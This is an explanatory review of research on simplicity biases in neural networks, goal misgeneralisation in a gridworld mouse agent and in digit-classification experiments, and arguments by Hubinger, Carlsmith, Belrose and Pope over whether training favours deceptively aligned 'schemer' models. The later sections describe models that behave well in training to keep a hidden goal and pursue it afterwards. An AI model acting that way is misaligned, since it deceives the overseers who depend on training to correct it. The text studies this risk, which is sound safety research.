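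Suppose a rule takes 50 bits to specify, either in a program or in one layer of a network. Applying it 100 times takes about 57 bits in a program and 5,000 bits in a network that applies it once per layer. A different function that applies a 200-bit rule once takes about 200 bits in either. The program prior therefore favours the repeated rule, while the network prior favours the single one. A network with only 50 layers cannot compute the repeated rule this way. The two priors could also rank goals differently, for instance if the intended goal requires an agent to follow a long chain of consequences while a rival goal depends on a visible cue.

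Some repeated rules have shortcuts, such as adding 300 once instead of adding 3 a hundred times. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes an architecture that, after L loops, can tell whether two points in a graph are connected by a path of up to 3^L steps. Seven loops cover 2,187 steps, so a network with separate layers would need only seven copies of the layer. The number of copies therefore depends on how far the network can compress the computation and need not equal the number of steps.

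*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) studied questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", which require looking up one fact and then using it to look up another. It measured how much information Transformers of different sizes could learn. The models appeared to need to learn each fact twice to answer without written steps, presumably because the two lookups happen in different layers. With chain of thought, they needed to learn each fact only once, since the model uses the same weights again for each step it writes. Probing the models' internal activity for duplicate facts did not confirm this explanation.

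Theory also predicts that chain of thought makes a large difference for longer chains of lookups. According to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a single layer is enough for any number of lookups with chain of thought. Without it, the constructions need either a very wide layer or internal vectors whose size grows exponentially with the number of lookups. Even two steps can be hard for large models to learn. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, answered a simple two-step question about birth years correctly about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

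*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) shows the limit on depth more directly. It trained models to decide whether one point in a graph is reachable from another in one to five steps. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers scored 77 per cent on six-step problems and did no better than chance on problems of eight or more steps. A model that reused its layers solved problems of up to eight steps. Reuse alone was not enough, since another recurrent model, which learned when to stop, solved six-step problems but fell to chance at eight because it stopped too early.

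### A code for Transformers that matches program length

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) sought a prior over Transformer weights that agrees with program length. They proved that some two-part MDL codes for the weights are asymptotically optimal. As a Transformer's depth and memory grow, the shortest message under such a code becomes as short as the shortest two-part message that describes the model with its shortest program, up to a constant independent of the data.

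In Shaw and colleagues' construction, a fixed set of weights makes the Transformer simulate a universal machine. All the layers share these weights, so a longer running time requires more layers but no more weights. The program is stored in a row of learned vectors placed before the input. They used the KL code from bits-back coding, and their prior was an adaptive mixture of Gaussians, like Hinton and van Camp's. The mixture can have narrow peaks at the values for 0 and 1, so each bit of the program takes one bit to send. The simulated machine never reads the vectors after the end of the program, so these can follow the prior and take no bits. A program of k bits therefore takes k bits plus a constant to send.

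This avoids Bushnaq's problem with unused weights, but only because the prior suits the construction. Spare vectors drawn from this prior hold ordinary 0s and 1s, which the machine ignores. A uniform prior would give them arbitrary values, which could interfere with the computation. The proof also concerns the shortest code for a function, and a Transformer may have much shorter codes for functions it computes without simulating a machine.

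Shaw and colleagues also calculated upper bounds for simpler codes, leaving out one feature at a time:

| Features of the code | Bits for a program of k bits, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Coarse weight values, adjustable program space, shared layers | k + log2 of the memory limit |
| Adjustable program space, shared layers | a multiple of k, + log2 of the memory limit |
| Shared layers | proportional to the memory limit |
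| None of these | proportional to the memory limit plus the time limit |

The last row matches the example of the repeated rule, because without shared layers the number of bits grows with the running time. If the network stores the program in the feedforward weights instead of the row of vectors, the bound grows with the square of the program's length.

Shaw and colleagues tested the Gaussian-mixture code on computing the parity of strings of 0s and 1s. They trained some Transformers from random weights and others from weights they had set by hand with a compiler, then tested them on strings longer than those in training.

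| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the labels only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Total description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Total description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The solution that started from hand-set weights took over 3,000 times fewer bits and was the only one to learn the general rule. It was simpler by both description length and program length, yet standard optimisers starting from random weights found nothing close to it, so the objective did not cause the failure in this case. Training can end with a goal other than the simplest one, even when the measure of simplicity agrees with program length.

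To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy its input, and random starting weights again led to a much longer description than weights set by hand. During training, the prior's separate Gaussians merged into a single broad peak. The short solution needs several narrow peaks, so that each weight can take one of a few exact values while adding little to the description length. Shaw and colleagues suggest that preventing the Gaussians from merging, or using a different kind of code, might help optimisers find simpler solutions.

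## A gridworld agent that learns to reach the corner before the cheese

Goal misgeneralisation is easiest to study in an environment small enough that we can calculate exactly how well any policy performs. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and in a neural network agent the weights determine the policy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses such an environment to test whether the learning coefficient λ helps explain which goals an agent learns and when.

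### The corner and the cheese

The agent is a simulated mouse in an empty room of 11 by 11 cells. Each episode starts with the mouse and a piece of cheese in different cells, and the mouse moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time. Reaching the cheese ends the episode with a reward of 1, discounted by 2 per cent for every step after the first, so cheese ten steps away is worth 0.98^9, or about 0.83. In the main experiment, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and can be anywhere in the other 60 per cent. (A caption in the paper gives the corner's share as about a third, but the stated settings imply 40 per cent.)

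The room is a simplified version of a maze designed to produce goal misgeneralisation, from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and going to the corner is a proxy goal that leads to the same behaviour whenever the cheese is there. The paper proves that if the proxy fails in at most a fraction ε of training situations, and returns lie between 0 and 1, then some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere comes within ε of the best training return. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of episodes, a corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 in return. A training method that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore stop at this policy.

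Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that this is possible. Predicting which policy training is likely to find also requires an account of the learner's bias, which λ helps provide.

### From loss to regret

An agent receives rewards instead of correct labels, so *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* replaces the loss with the regret G, the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own. After n episodes, a weight setting w has a posterior probability proportional to

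φ(w) exp(−n G_n(w))

where φ is the prior over weights and G_n(w) is the regret of w as estimated from those episodes. The estimate needs a correction, because the agent produced the episodes with other weights. Each episode counts for more if w makes its actions more likely than the original weights did, and for less if w makes them less likely.

With this posterior, the free energy formula keeps its form, and its leading terms become nG + λ log n. The proof assumes that no episode's return can exceed the optimal policy's expected return from the same starting position. This holds here because every action has a fixed result, but it doesn't hold in most environments that involve chance. For a policy that is only locally optimal, such as going to the corner, one also has to check a condition on how much the regret estimates vary.

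Regret also has no natural unit, whereas a supervised loss is measured in nats. Making the cheese worth 10 instead of 1 would leave the best policy unchanged but multiply every regret by ten, so the posterior would shift away from a bad policy after fewer episodes. The theory therefore gives the number of episodes only relative to a chosen reward scale.

### Three phases of training

The agent is a convolutional network trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. During training, its policy stays nearly constant for long periods and then changes quickly. The table shows the three main phases, with LLC estimates from 25 networks trained from different random seeds. The regrets are exact values for idealised mice that follow each description perfectly and have no time limit.

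| Phase | Policy | Regret | Estimated LLC (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability, whatever the positions | 0.51 | 28 ± 6 |
| 2 | Go to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on a shortest route | 0.37 | 126 ± 47 |
| 3 | Take a shortest route to the cheese | 0 | 329 ± 85 |

In phase 2, the mouse behaves perfectly when the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is placed at random, the mouse reaches it from only 29 per cent of starting positions, those where the cheese is on the way to the corner. In the main run, stopping training after 2,000 steps would have produced an agent with this policy.

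Regret falls and the LLC rises from each phase to the next, as the theory predicts. But the LLC estimates have a problem also seen with the Pythia models. Each estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret among networks sampled near the trained one, so an estimate of 329 means an average rise of 0.33. These sampled networks are nearly as bad as the corner-seeking policy and hardly count as near-optimal. Regret also has a maximum, so it can rise further from a good policy than from a bad one. This alone could raise the estimates in later phases.

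But regret cannot be the whole explanation, because the LLC estimate gradually falls during phase 3 while the policy hardly changes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, studied this decline in ten runs and found that other measures of the network's complexity also fell. They think that training continues to simplify how the network represents a policy it has already learned.

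Program length would barely distinguish phase 2 from phase 3. Both policies need only a few comparisons between the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and the corner-seeking program may be longer, because it has to keep the mouse from walking past cheese on its way. By contrast, the estimated LLCs give the corner-seeking policy an advantage of about 2,700 bits at 10,000 episodes, before accounting for regret.

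### When the simpler policy wins

Suppose policy A has a regret 0.01 higher than policy B but a λ lower by 20. Ignoring smaller terms, the posterior favours A as long as

0.01 n < 20 ln n

The two sides are equal at about 19,800 episodes. At 10,000 episodes, A's extra regret adds 100 nats to its free energy, but its lower λ subtracts 184, so A is still far more probable. At 40,000 episodes, the regret adds 400 nats and the lower λ subtracts only 212. If the reward were ten times as large, the two sides would be equal at about 1,460 episodes.

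A wrong but simple goal can therefore persist for a long time if training rarely penalises it. In the gridworld, a corner-seeking mouse loses 0.62 on average when the cheese is placed at random. With the LLCs in the table, cheese-seeking overtakes corner-seeking after about 4,600 episodes if 60 per cent of episodes place the cheese at random. If only 1 per cent do, it takes about 421,000 episodes.

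If the two goals earn exactly the same reward throughout training, the simpler one is favoured, and a λ lower by 20 makes it about 10^86 times as probable after 20,000 episodes. The LLCs in the table don't apply here, though. If the cheese is always in the corner, weight changes that only spoil the mouse's behaviour when the cheese is elsewhere no longer raise its regret, so the λ of a cheese-seeking network falls too. When *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* re-estimated the LLCs using only corner episodes, the move from phase 2 to phase 3 often still appeared as a spike, but the estimates varied much more. Agents trained only with cheese in the corner go to the corner wherever the cheese is.

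The theory explains phase 2 less well. Moving from phase 1 to phase 2 raises the LLC by about 700 for each unit of regret removed, compared with about 540 for the move to phase 3. By the leading terms of the free energy, phase 2 is therefore never the most probable of the three, and the posterior would jump straight from phase 1 to phase 3 at about 5,000 episodes. The researchers used a statistical test on 23 runs to show that the LLC is not a linear function of regret, and it found a difference in the same direction. An error that multiplied all the LLCs by the same factor would not change the conclusion about phase 2, though the smaller terms of the free energy might. The agent probably seeks the corner for so long at least partly because of gradient-based training, rather than because that behavior is more probable under the posterior.

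The researchers also varied the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese (40, 50, 60 or 70 per cent) and the discount, with 14 or 15 runs for each combination. The results fit the theory only in part:

- Agents took longer to leave phase 1 when the discount for each step was smaller. The theory predicts this, because a slow route to the corner then loses less reward.
- Each additional ten percentage points of random episodes delayed the move from phase 1 to phase 2 by about 69 training steps. At the main discount, more random episodes increase the difference in regret between these phases, so the theory predicts an earlier move if the LLCs stay the same.
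- With the smallest discount, 1 per cent per step, and 60 or 70 per cent random episodes, every agent skipped phase 2.

When the cheese was always placed at random, none of the phases that favour the corner appeared.

### A few starting positions with a large effect

Elliott and colleagues looked inside the network for the cause of the switch from corner to cheese. They measured susceptibilities, which indicate how much the complexity of one part of a network would change if a particular starting position became slightly more common. In phase 1, a few positions stood out even though the mouse could not reach the cheese from them. In these, the mouse starts on the top row with the cheese just below the corner, or in the left column with the cheese just to the right of the corner.

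They then trained new agents without these positions, only about 20 of the 14,520 possible starts. By the end of training, 67 per cent of the agents had reached the cheese-seeking phase, compared with 91 per cent under normal training. Removing the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner made no significant difference (89 per cent).

The regret–complexity trade-off cannot explain an effect of this size, because the removed positions account for less than 0.1 per cent of training episodes and leaving them out hardly changes the regret of either policy. A more likely explanation is that a corner-seeking mouse passes right next to the cheese in these episodes, so a single stray move earns the reward and begins to reinforce moving towards the cheese. The goal an agent learns may therefore depend on whether training includes a few such near misses, even when the goals' overall rewards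 and complexities barely change.

The network may also handle different starting positions differently. Early in phase 3, the susceptibilities separated positions that the corner-seeking policy already solved from those that required new behaviour. Elliott and colleagues suggested that the network had kept a simpler routine from phase 2 for the positions it already solved. Later tests, in which the researchers tried to steer agents by altering their internal activity, complicated this idea. The difference between steering directions was larger in agents that had skipped phase 2, but a leftover routine should have made it larger in agents that had visited phase 2. Most of the apparent effect of visiting phase 2 came from how long agents had then spent in phase 3.

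### Colour, digits and watermarks

Supervised learning offers a cleaner test of when a network drops a simple feature for a reliable one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses MDL to predict how many training examples this takes. In this account, a network behaves as if it minimised the total length of a two-part message that describes the model and then the labels. A simple feature shortens the description of the model, which is sent only once, but a reliable feature saves bits on every label, so the network switches to the reliable feature once there are enough examples.

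Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In the first experiment, the digit always determined the correct label, while its colour predicted the label 75 per cent of the time. At best, a model that uses only colour needs about 0.81 bits to encode each label. If describing a model that reads digits took 2,000 more bits than describing one that reads colours, the network should switch to digits at about 2,500 examples. If colour were right 99 per cent of the time, the switch would come at about 25,000. As in the gridworld, the network relies on the misleading feature for longer when that feature rarely fails.

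In a second experiment, the more complex feature, a combination of watermark and colour, was the unreliable one. The researchers flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so the digit predicted the label only 85 per cent of the time. Colour carried no information on its own, because red meant "at least 5" in half the images and "less than 5" in the other half. A watermark at the edge of each image showed which rule applied, but to use it a network had to memorise 100 random patterns, 50 for each rule. The theory predicts that the network will rely on digits at moderate amounts of data and switch to the watermark and colour with more. The extra data would make the network less robust, because this combination would fail on new images with different watermarks.

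Marty and colleagues estimated the bits for each model by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They used a prequential code like Blier and Ollivier's and counted the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the network had learned the feature. They then trained ordinary networks on all the features together. They shuffled each feature in turn and measured the drop in accuracy to see which feature a network relied on.

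The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. Making a feature less predictive caused the network to stop using it sooner, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it compares models that each use a single feature.

This is strong evidence that one can predict the switch, but it does not show that program length determines it. The estimates come from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature, so "simple" here means that this network can learn the feature from few examples. Program length gives a similar result for random watermarks, because no short rule can replace memorising them, but the two measures could differ for other features. All the networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the task was artificial.

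*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the same trade-off could affect reward models, which learn from human preferences and then supply the reward for training a language model. The rule "longer answers are better" may be much simpler to represent than real quality and may fit a small set of preferences almost as well. This is plausible, but the gridworld experiments do not test it.

### Shape, colour and earlier goals

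When two goals earn the same reward, what an agent learns depends entirely on its bias. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many such cases. They trained agents with convolutional networks to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. During this training, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earn the same reward. They then presented the agents with pairs of objects to test whether they had learned to value the colour, the shape or both.

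The main analysis covered 108 agents. Twelve trained on a single object, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 trained on one object and then on a second, for 3 million steps each. The tests used 24 objects, some with a new colour or one of two new shapes, which gives 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back. Three patterns stood out:

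- Shape usually influenced choices more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the cross.
- A feature shared by both goals grew stronger and held back the new one. After training on another red object, an agent that went on to train on a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than it would have otherwise.

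Program length would, if anything, predict a preference for colour rather than the observed preference for shape, because a program that reads pixels can recognise red from a few colour values but must compare pixels in different places to recognise a cross. Brown and Young attribute the result to a known bias of convolutional networks. A Bayesian posterior over the weights of such a network might share this bias, but the experiment did not measure the volumes or learning coefficients needed to find out.

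They explain the third pattern with a simple model in which training on an object stops once its total value reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 10, and that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises both, but raises a cross four times as fast as red or a ring. Starting from zero, training on a red cross gives 8 to crosses and 2 to red. The final values after training on two objects then depend on the order:

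| Order of training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring, then red cross | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 6 | 8 | 4 |

In the first order, red is already worth 5 when training on the cross begins, so the agent needs only 5 more points, 4 of which go to crosses. Both agents have learned both tasks, but one values crosses twice as much as the other.

A posterior based on all the episodes from both stages would not depend on the order of the stages, because the evidence would be the same. The length of a program that pursues a goal also does not depend on what the agent learned before. The effect of order therefore comes from the training process. The persistence of early goals need not, because a Bayesian learner that remembers both stages would also keep what it learned in the first.

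The order of the training stages has a small effect overall. Brown and Young fitted their full model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases, compared with 87.1 per cent for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 77.3 per cent for a version that used only the last stage. In these agents, the choice of earlier goal mattered much more than whether it came first. However, each agent had only one random seed, and all of them used the same kind of network.

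## Deceptive goals, arguments from weight space and measurements

The corner-seeking mouse fails visibly once the cheese is somewhere else. Other goals could be harder to detect because an agent might hide them. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well during training to keep a different goal and pursue it later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* calls such models schemers. A capable schemer would act just like an aligned model throughout training, so the training data could not favour one over the other. Which one emerged would then depend on the bias of the training process. Hubinger and Carlsmith both discuss arguments that this bias favours deception because deceptive goals are simpler or more numerous.

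### Hubinger's argument from simplicity

Hubinger considers two pictures of training. In one, the result depends heavily on the path that training takes. In the other, all paths lead to the simplest model that fits the data, and here the argument is about weights. As evidence for this picture, Hubinger cites grokking and the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD reaches functions about as often as random sampling does (later experiments found less agreement). The argument has six steps:

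1. Training is so demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands the intended goal.
2. A model that understands the goal may be internally aligned, with the intended goal written into its weights. It may be corrigibly aligned, with a pointer to the place in its knowledge of the world where that goal is described. Or it may be deceptively aligned, with an unrelated long-term goal and the insight that it should behave well for now.
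3. All these models perform perfectly in training, so training selects the simplest.
4. Each model consists of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal, and only the goal differs much in complexity.
5. An aligned model needs enough bits to specify the intended goal or a reliable pointer to it. A deceptive model can have the simplest long-term goal there is, such as making paperclips.
6. As the intended goal gets more complicated, the aligned models need more bits and the deceptive model does not. If the intended goal is complicated enough, the deceptive model is the simplest.

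Hubinger also presents this as a counting argument: there is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal, several ways to point to it, and a huge number of long-term goals that would lead a model to behave as intended during training. The more goals that qualify, the fewer bits it takes to specify one of them.

Step 3 assumes that weight space favours algorithms with short descriptions, but the lookup table of Lau and colleagues and the repeated rule in a network with separate layers show that it need not. Step 4 is also doubtful, because a deceptive model must also locate the intended goal in its world model to behave well. Hubinger answers that the model can work out the goal as it goes along. A duckling that learns to follow the first thing it sees has a pointer to its mother that fails if a human raises it. A deceptive duckling would follow whatever it believed the training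 rewarded, so it would not need the right pointer built in.

The size of the saving is unclear even if one accepts this answer. Suppose a world model contains a million concepts and the goal is a pointer to one of them. If all the pointers are equally long, each takes about 20 bits, and "paperclips" is no simpler than "what the developers want". Deception saves bits only if the world model has no concept for the intended goal, or if the pointer to that concept is longer.

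Hubinger accepts that deception makes a model slower, since it has to reason from its own goal to what training rewards before it can act. The results of this reasoning exist only in the network's activations, so Hubinger counts them as extra computation, not extra weights. That distinction holds only partly in a network whose layers don't share weights, where extra steps may need extra copies of the same weights unless the model reasons in a written chain of thought.

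Hubinger doubts that a bias towards speed will prevent deception, because it seems to make models worse. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the highest test loss.

The argument for path-dependent training doesn't depend on these claims about volume. Early in training, a model might learn rough proxies for the intended goal and also learn how training works. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal could then be a small change that immediately improves performance, because the model would begin to use its knowledge of what training rewards. Hubinger thinks gradient descent might make this change more easily than it could perfect the proxy. Training could then produce deceptive models even if they occupied only a small part of weight space.

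### The arguments in Carlsmith's report

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes two counting arguments from Carlsmith. The strict argument is that non-schemers need a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while schemers can earn it with almost any goal that extends beyond the training episode. There are therefore "more" schemers, so other things being equal we should expect SGD to select one. Carlsmith finds a hazier argument more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith admits that this second argument is "not especially principled".

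The simplicity argument in Carlsmith's report is close to Hubinger's: schemers can have very simple goals because nearly any goal can lead to scheming. Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by how many of a network's parameters something uses, and warns against defining "simpler" as "more probable". That definition would make it trivially true that training prefers simple goals, without helping us identify which goals are simple.

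*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments: we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. But counting the options doesn't give us the probability of drawing each one. If we list a million deceptive goals and one intended goal, we still don't know how often training will produce each of them.

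### Belrose and Pope's reply

Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions from pairs to answers has about 430 million digits. A training set of 992 problems rules out most of these functions, but the number remaining still has about 430 million digits. Almost all of the remaining functions give wrong answers to nearly every new problem, yet real networks do learn to add.

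Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad functions. They trained "poisoned" networks with a penalty for doing well on extra examples. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many of them were close in weight space to the good solutions SGD normally finds.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the only two are "the model schemes" and "it does not", each gets 50 per cent, whereas a list of individual goals might give scheming nearly 100 per cent. They reject the principle altogether and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent.

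The proposal to count weight settings instead of goals came up in the discussion around the published essay, not in the essay itself. Belrose said there that a correct version would use the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. Belrose would not call this a counting argument, because it does not assume that unknown possibilities are equally likely. The claim that more weight settings lead to scheming than to honest behaviour would then be empirical and could easily be false.

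Hubinger replied that the argument had always been about counting programs, not functions, and that counting programs favours generalisation. For example, if memorising the training examples uses 4 million bits of an 8-million-bit file, the other 4 million are free, so 2^4,000,000 files memorise. If a rule for addition uses 1,000 bits, 2^7,999,000 files contain it. Files with the general rule vastly outnumber those that memorise, even though the memorising files can do almost anything on new problems.

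This reply answers the overfitting example, but it does not establish that deception is likely. Hubinger was willing to count over a network's actual parameters but thought nobody understands them well enough to do so. Belrose objected that a result about programs is weak evidence about gradient descent on a network. They therefore agreed on what needed to be measured, though neither had measured it.

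Belrose and Pope also question whether networks have a separate goal. Hubinger's step 4 needs something like a slot that can hold any goal while the planning procedure stays the same. Belrose and Pope argue that this design is inefficient because it must retain information that is useless for the current goal, and that training a whole network for one task usually works better. They see an AI's goals as a summary of its behaviour, which may consist of many habits triggered by different situations. If that is right, "the bits needed to specify the goal" may not refer to any identifiable part of the weights. This objection counts more against Hubinger's decomposition than against the use of volume, because one can still measure the share of weight space that produces a given pattern of behaviour.

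They add two reasons to think that the bias of real networks works against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Networks are also biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour completely on a subtle sign that it is no longer being tested. They don't estimate either effect in bits. Trained language models do respond sharply to small cues when their data require it, so the bias towards smooth functions is not absolute.

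A commenter on the same essay pointed to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin, which was always on the right. Moving the coin in about 2 per cent of training episodes was enough to correct this. The agent learned the intended policy even though countless strange ones would also have fitted those episodes. Another commenter replied that such an agent cannot scheme, whereas for a model that understands its training, every long-term goal is compatible with every training problem, so extra episodes might not rule out any goal.

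### The missing number of bits

The dispute comes down to comparing numbers of bits, here for an idealised machine with unused bits. Suppose all capable models share a world model and a planning procedure. Let I be the number of additional bits that make a model pursue the intended goal, and D the number that make it pursue whatever long-term goal it happens to contain while behaving well for now, excluding the bits for that goal.

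If a particular goal g takes L(g) bits, the share of models that pursue it deceptively is proportional to 2^(−D−L(g)). Adding up all the goals gives 2^−D times the sum of 2^−L(g), and in any prefix-free code that sum is at most 1. So however many deceptive goals there are, the ratio of deceptive to intended models is at most

2^(I − D)

The number of possible goals can offset the bits needed to specify each goal, but no other bits. The commenter who discussed CoinRun agents illustrated this with strings, saying that "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness" and that random memory contents can fill in the rest.

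This also shows when Hubinger's two versions differ. Hubinger estimates the size of each class from its simplest member. If there are 1,024 deceptive goals of 10 bits each, each contributes a share of 2^(−D−10), and together they contribute 2^−D, so the estimate for deception is too low by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits.

Hubinger and Carlsmith's simplicity arguments require I to be larger than D. If I is 100 bits, deceptive models can be up to 1,024 times as common as intended ones when D is 90 bits, while intended models are at least 1,024 times as common when D is 110. Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 per cent would require D to exceed I by about 10 bits if it rested on volume alone. Hubinger says it is unclear whether the gap is more like 10 bits or 10,000. Developers might overcome a 10-bit gap with a modest change, such as combining several models, but a 10,000-bit gap could require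 a fundamentally different way of training.

A proxy that fails during training belongs in the same comparison, but its total is the P bits it takes plus the bits lost on every training example it gets wrong. It can therefore have the shortest total only while its failures are rare, as in the gridworld. A successful schemer loses no such bits, and more data of the same kind would not count against it.

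The answer also depends on which abilities any useful agent needs. If these include planning far ahead and understanding its own training, the bits for them belong to the shared part and D may be small, but if only deception requires these abilities, all their bits count towards D. Hubinger points out that language models already encode many facts about how training works, because predicting text such as machine-learning papers requires them. Some of the knowledge that deception requires therefore belongs to the shared part, though we can't infer from this how large D is.

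Program length alone doesn't determine whether I or D is larger inside a network. Suppose that on a universal machine I is 100 bits and D is 90, which favours deception by up to 1,024 to 1. If a network needs one bit of weight space for each bit of the goal but two for each bit of the deceptive reasoning, because several layers repeat parts of it, D becomes 180 and the odds are at least 2^80 to 1 against deception. An architecture in which the intended goal needs several copies could have the opposite effect.

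Unused weights also differ from unread bits on a tape. A random string in the goal position of an idealised program counts as a goal by assumption. But random values in part of a network may just produce noise, in which case most settings would not give a coherent long-term goal. That would lower the sum over goals and therefore the share of deceptive models.

### Simple and wrong solutions in singular learning theory

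Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make a related argument using the learning coefficient λ. They imagine that developers specify good behaviour with a constitution and thousands of pages of rules, and that the aligned solution fits these data best. A shortcut that complies with most of the rules may fit slightly worse but have a lower λ. In that case, the free energy formula implies that the posterior favours the shortcut until there are enough data, so even a perfect specification does not guarantee an aligned model.

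This mechanism can favour the corner over the cheese, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the misaligned solution is simpler without measuring it. Their main example from practice pairs simplicity with good generalisation. Carroll and colleagues trained Transformers to do linear regression from examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. This supports the claim that training can pass through simple solutions on its way to more accurate ones, but it gives no reason to expect the simple ones to be misaligned.

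Unlike a shortcut, deception need not fit the training data any worse. If the losses are equal, only λ and the smaller terms matter, and λ could favour either side. In a successful schemer, the weights that determine its final goal can vary without changing its behaviour in training, so they add little or nothing to λ, like the unused table entries of a Turing machine. But errors in the weights that carry out the deceptive reasoning raise the loss, so those weights do add to λ.

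Suppose an aligned model needs 40 independently constrained directions to represent the intended goal, and a schemer needs 30 for its additional reasoning. If each direction adds 1/2 to λ, the schemer's λ is lower by 5. With a million data points, the leading terms make the schemer's region 10^30 times as probable as the aligned model's. If the schemer needs 50 directions instead, the aligned model's region is more probable by the same factor. These counts are invented, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

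Others doubt that simplicity pushes in either direction. In an online discussion, one participant argued that a preference for simple or general solutions has practically no effect on whether a model ends up with human values. Another thought that the values a model learns depend largely on a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Assuming that simplicity favors neither goal is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the architecture or the goals. For two particular goals in a particular network, though, an exact tie would be a coincidence. A gap of only 10 bits changes the odds a thousandfold, but we don't know which goal the gap would favor.

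### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Belrose later worked with Adam Scherlis on a way to measure volume in networks far too large for random guessing. The local volume estimator in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* works outwards from one trained network:

1. Record the trained network's output probabilities on a set of inputs.
2. Pick a random direction in weight space and find how far the weights can move along it before the average KL divergence from the original outputs reaches a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats.
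3. Convert this distance r into a volume. With n weights, the volume is proportional to r^n.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

The region contains every weight setting that a straight line from the trained network can reach without crossing the cutoff. Its ordinary volume is often infinite, so Scherlis and Belrose usually measure its probability under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights.

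The method greatly underestimates the volume of regions that are much wider in some directions than in others. Suppose the region extends a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.1. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, including the narrow ones, so it reaches the edge of the region at about 0.014. This is too short by a factor of about 7, and the volume estimate multiplies that factor once for every weight. For a network with a million weights, the estimate is too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude.

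In theory the average over all directions is still correct, because a few extremely rare directions reach far enough to make up the difference. In practice nobody will ever sample them, so almost all the errors are underestimates of the volume. The probability of overestimating it by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m, so one can treat the result as a lower bound on volume and an upper bound on description length.

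Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem with importance sampling. They stretch each random direction towards the axes that seem wide, then divide by a correction factor to keep the average right. They estimate which axes are wide from the record that the optimiser Adam keeps of how large each weight's gradients have been. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid and the stretching matched it exactly, every sample would give the true volume. Because overestimates are so unlikely, they could compare ways of stretching by checking which gave the largest result. In a network with 4,810 weights, using Adam's record did much better than not stretching, while using the full Hessian surprisingly hardly helped.

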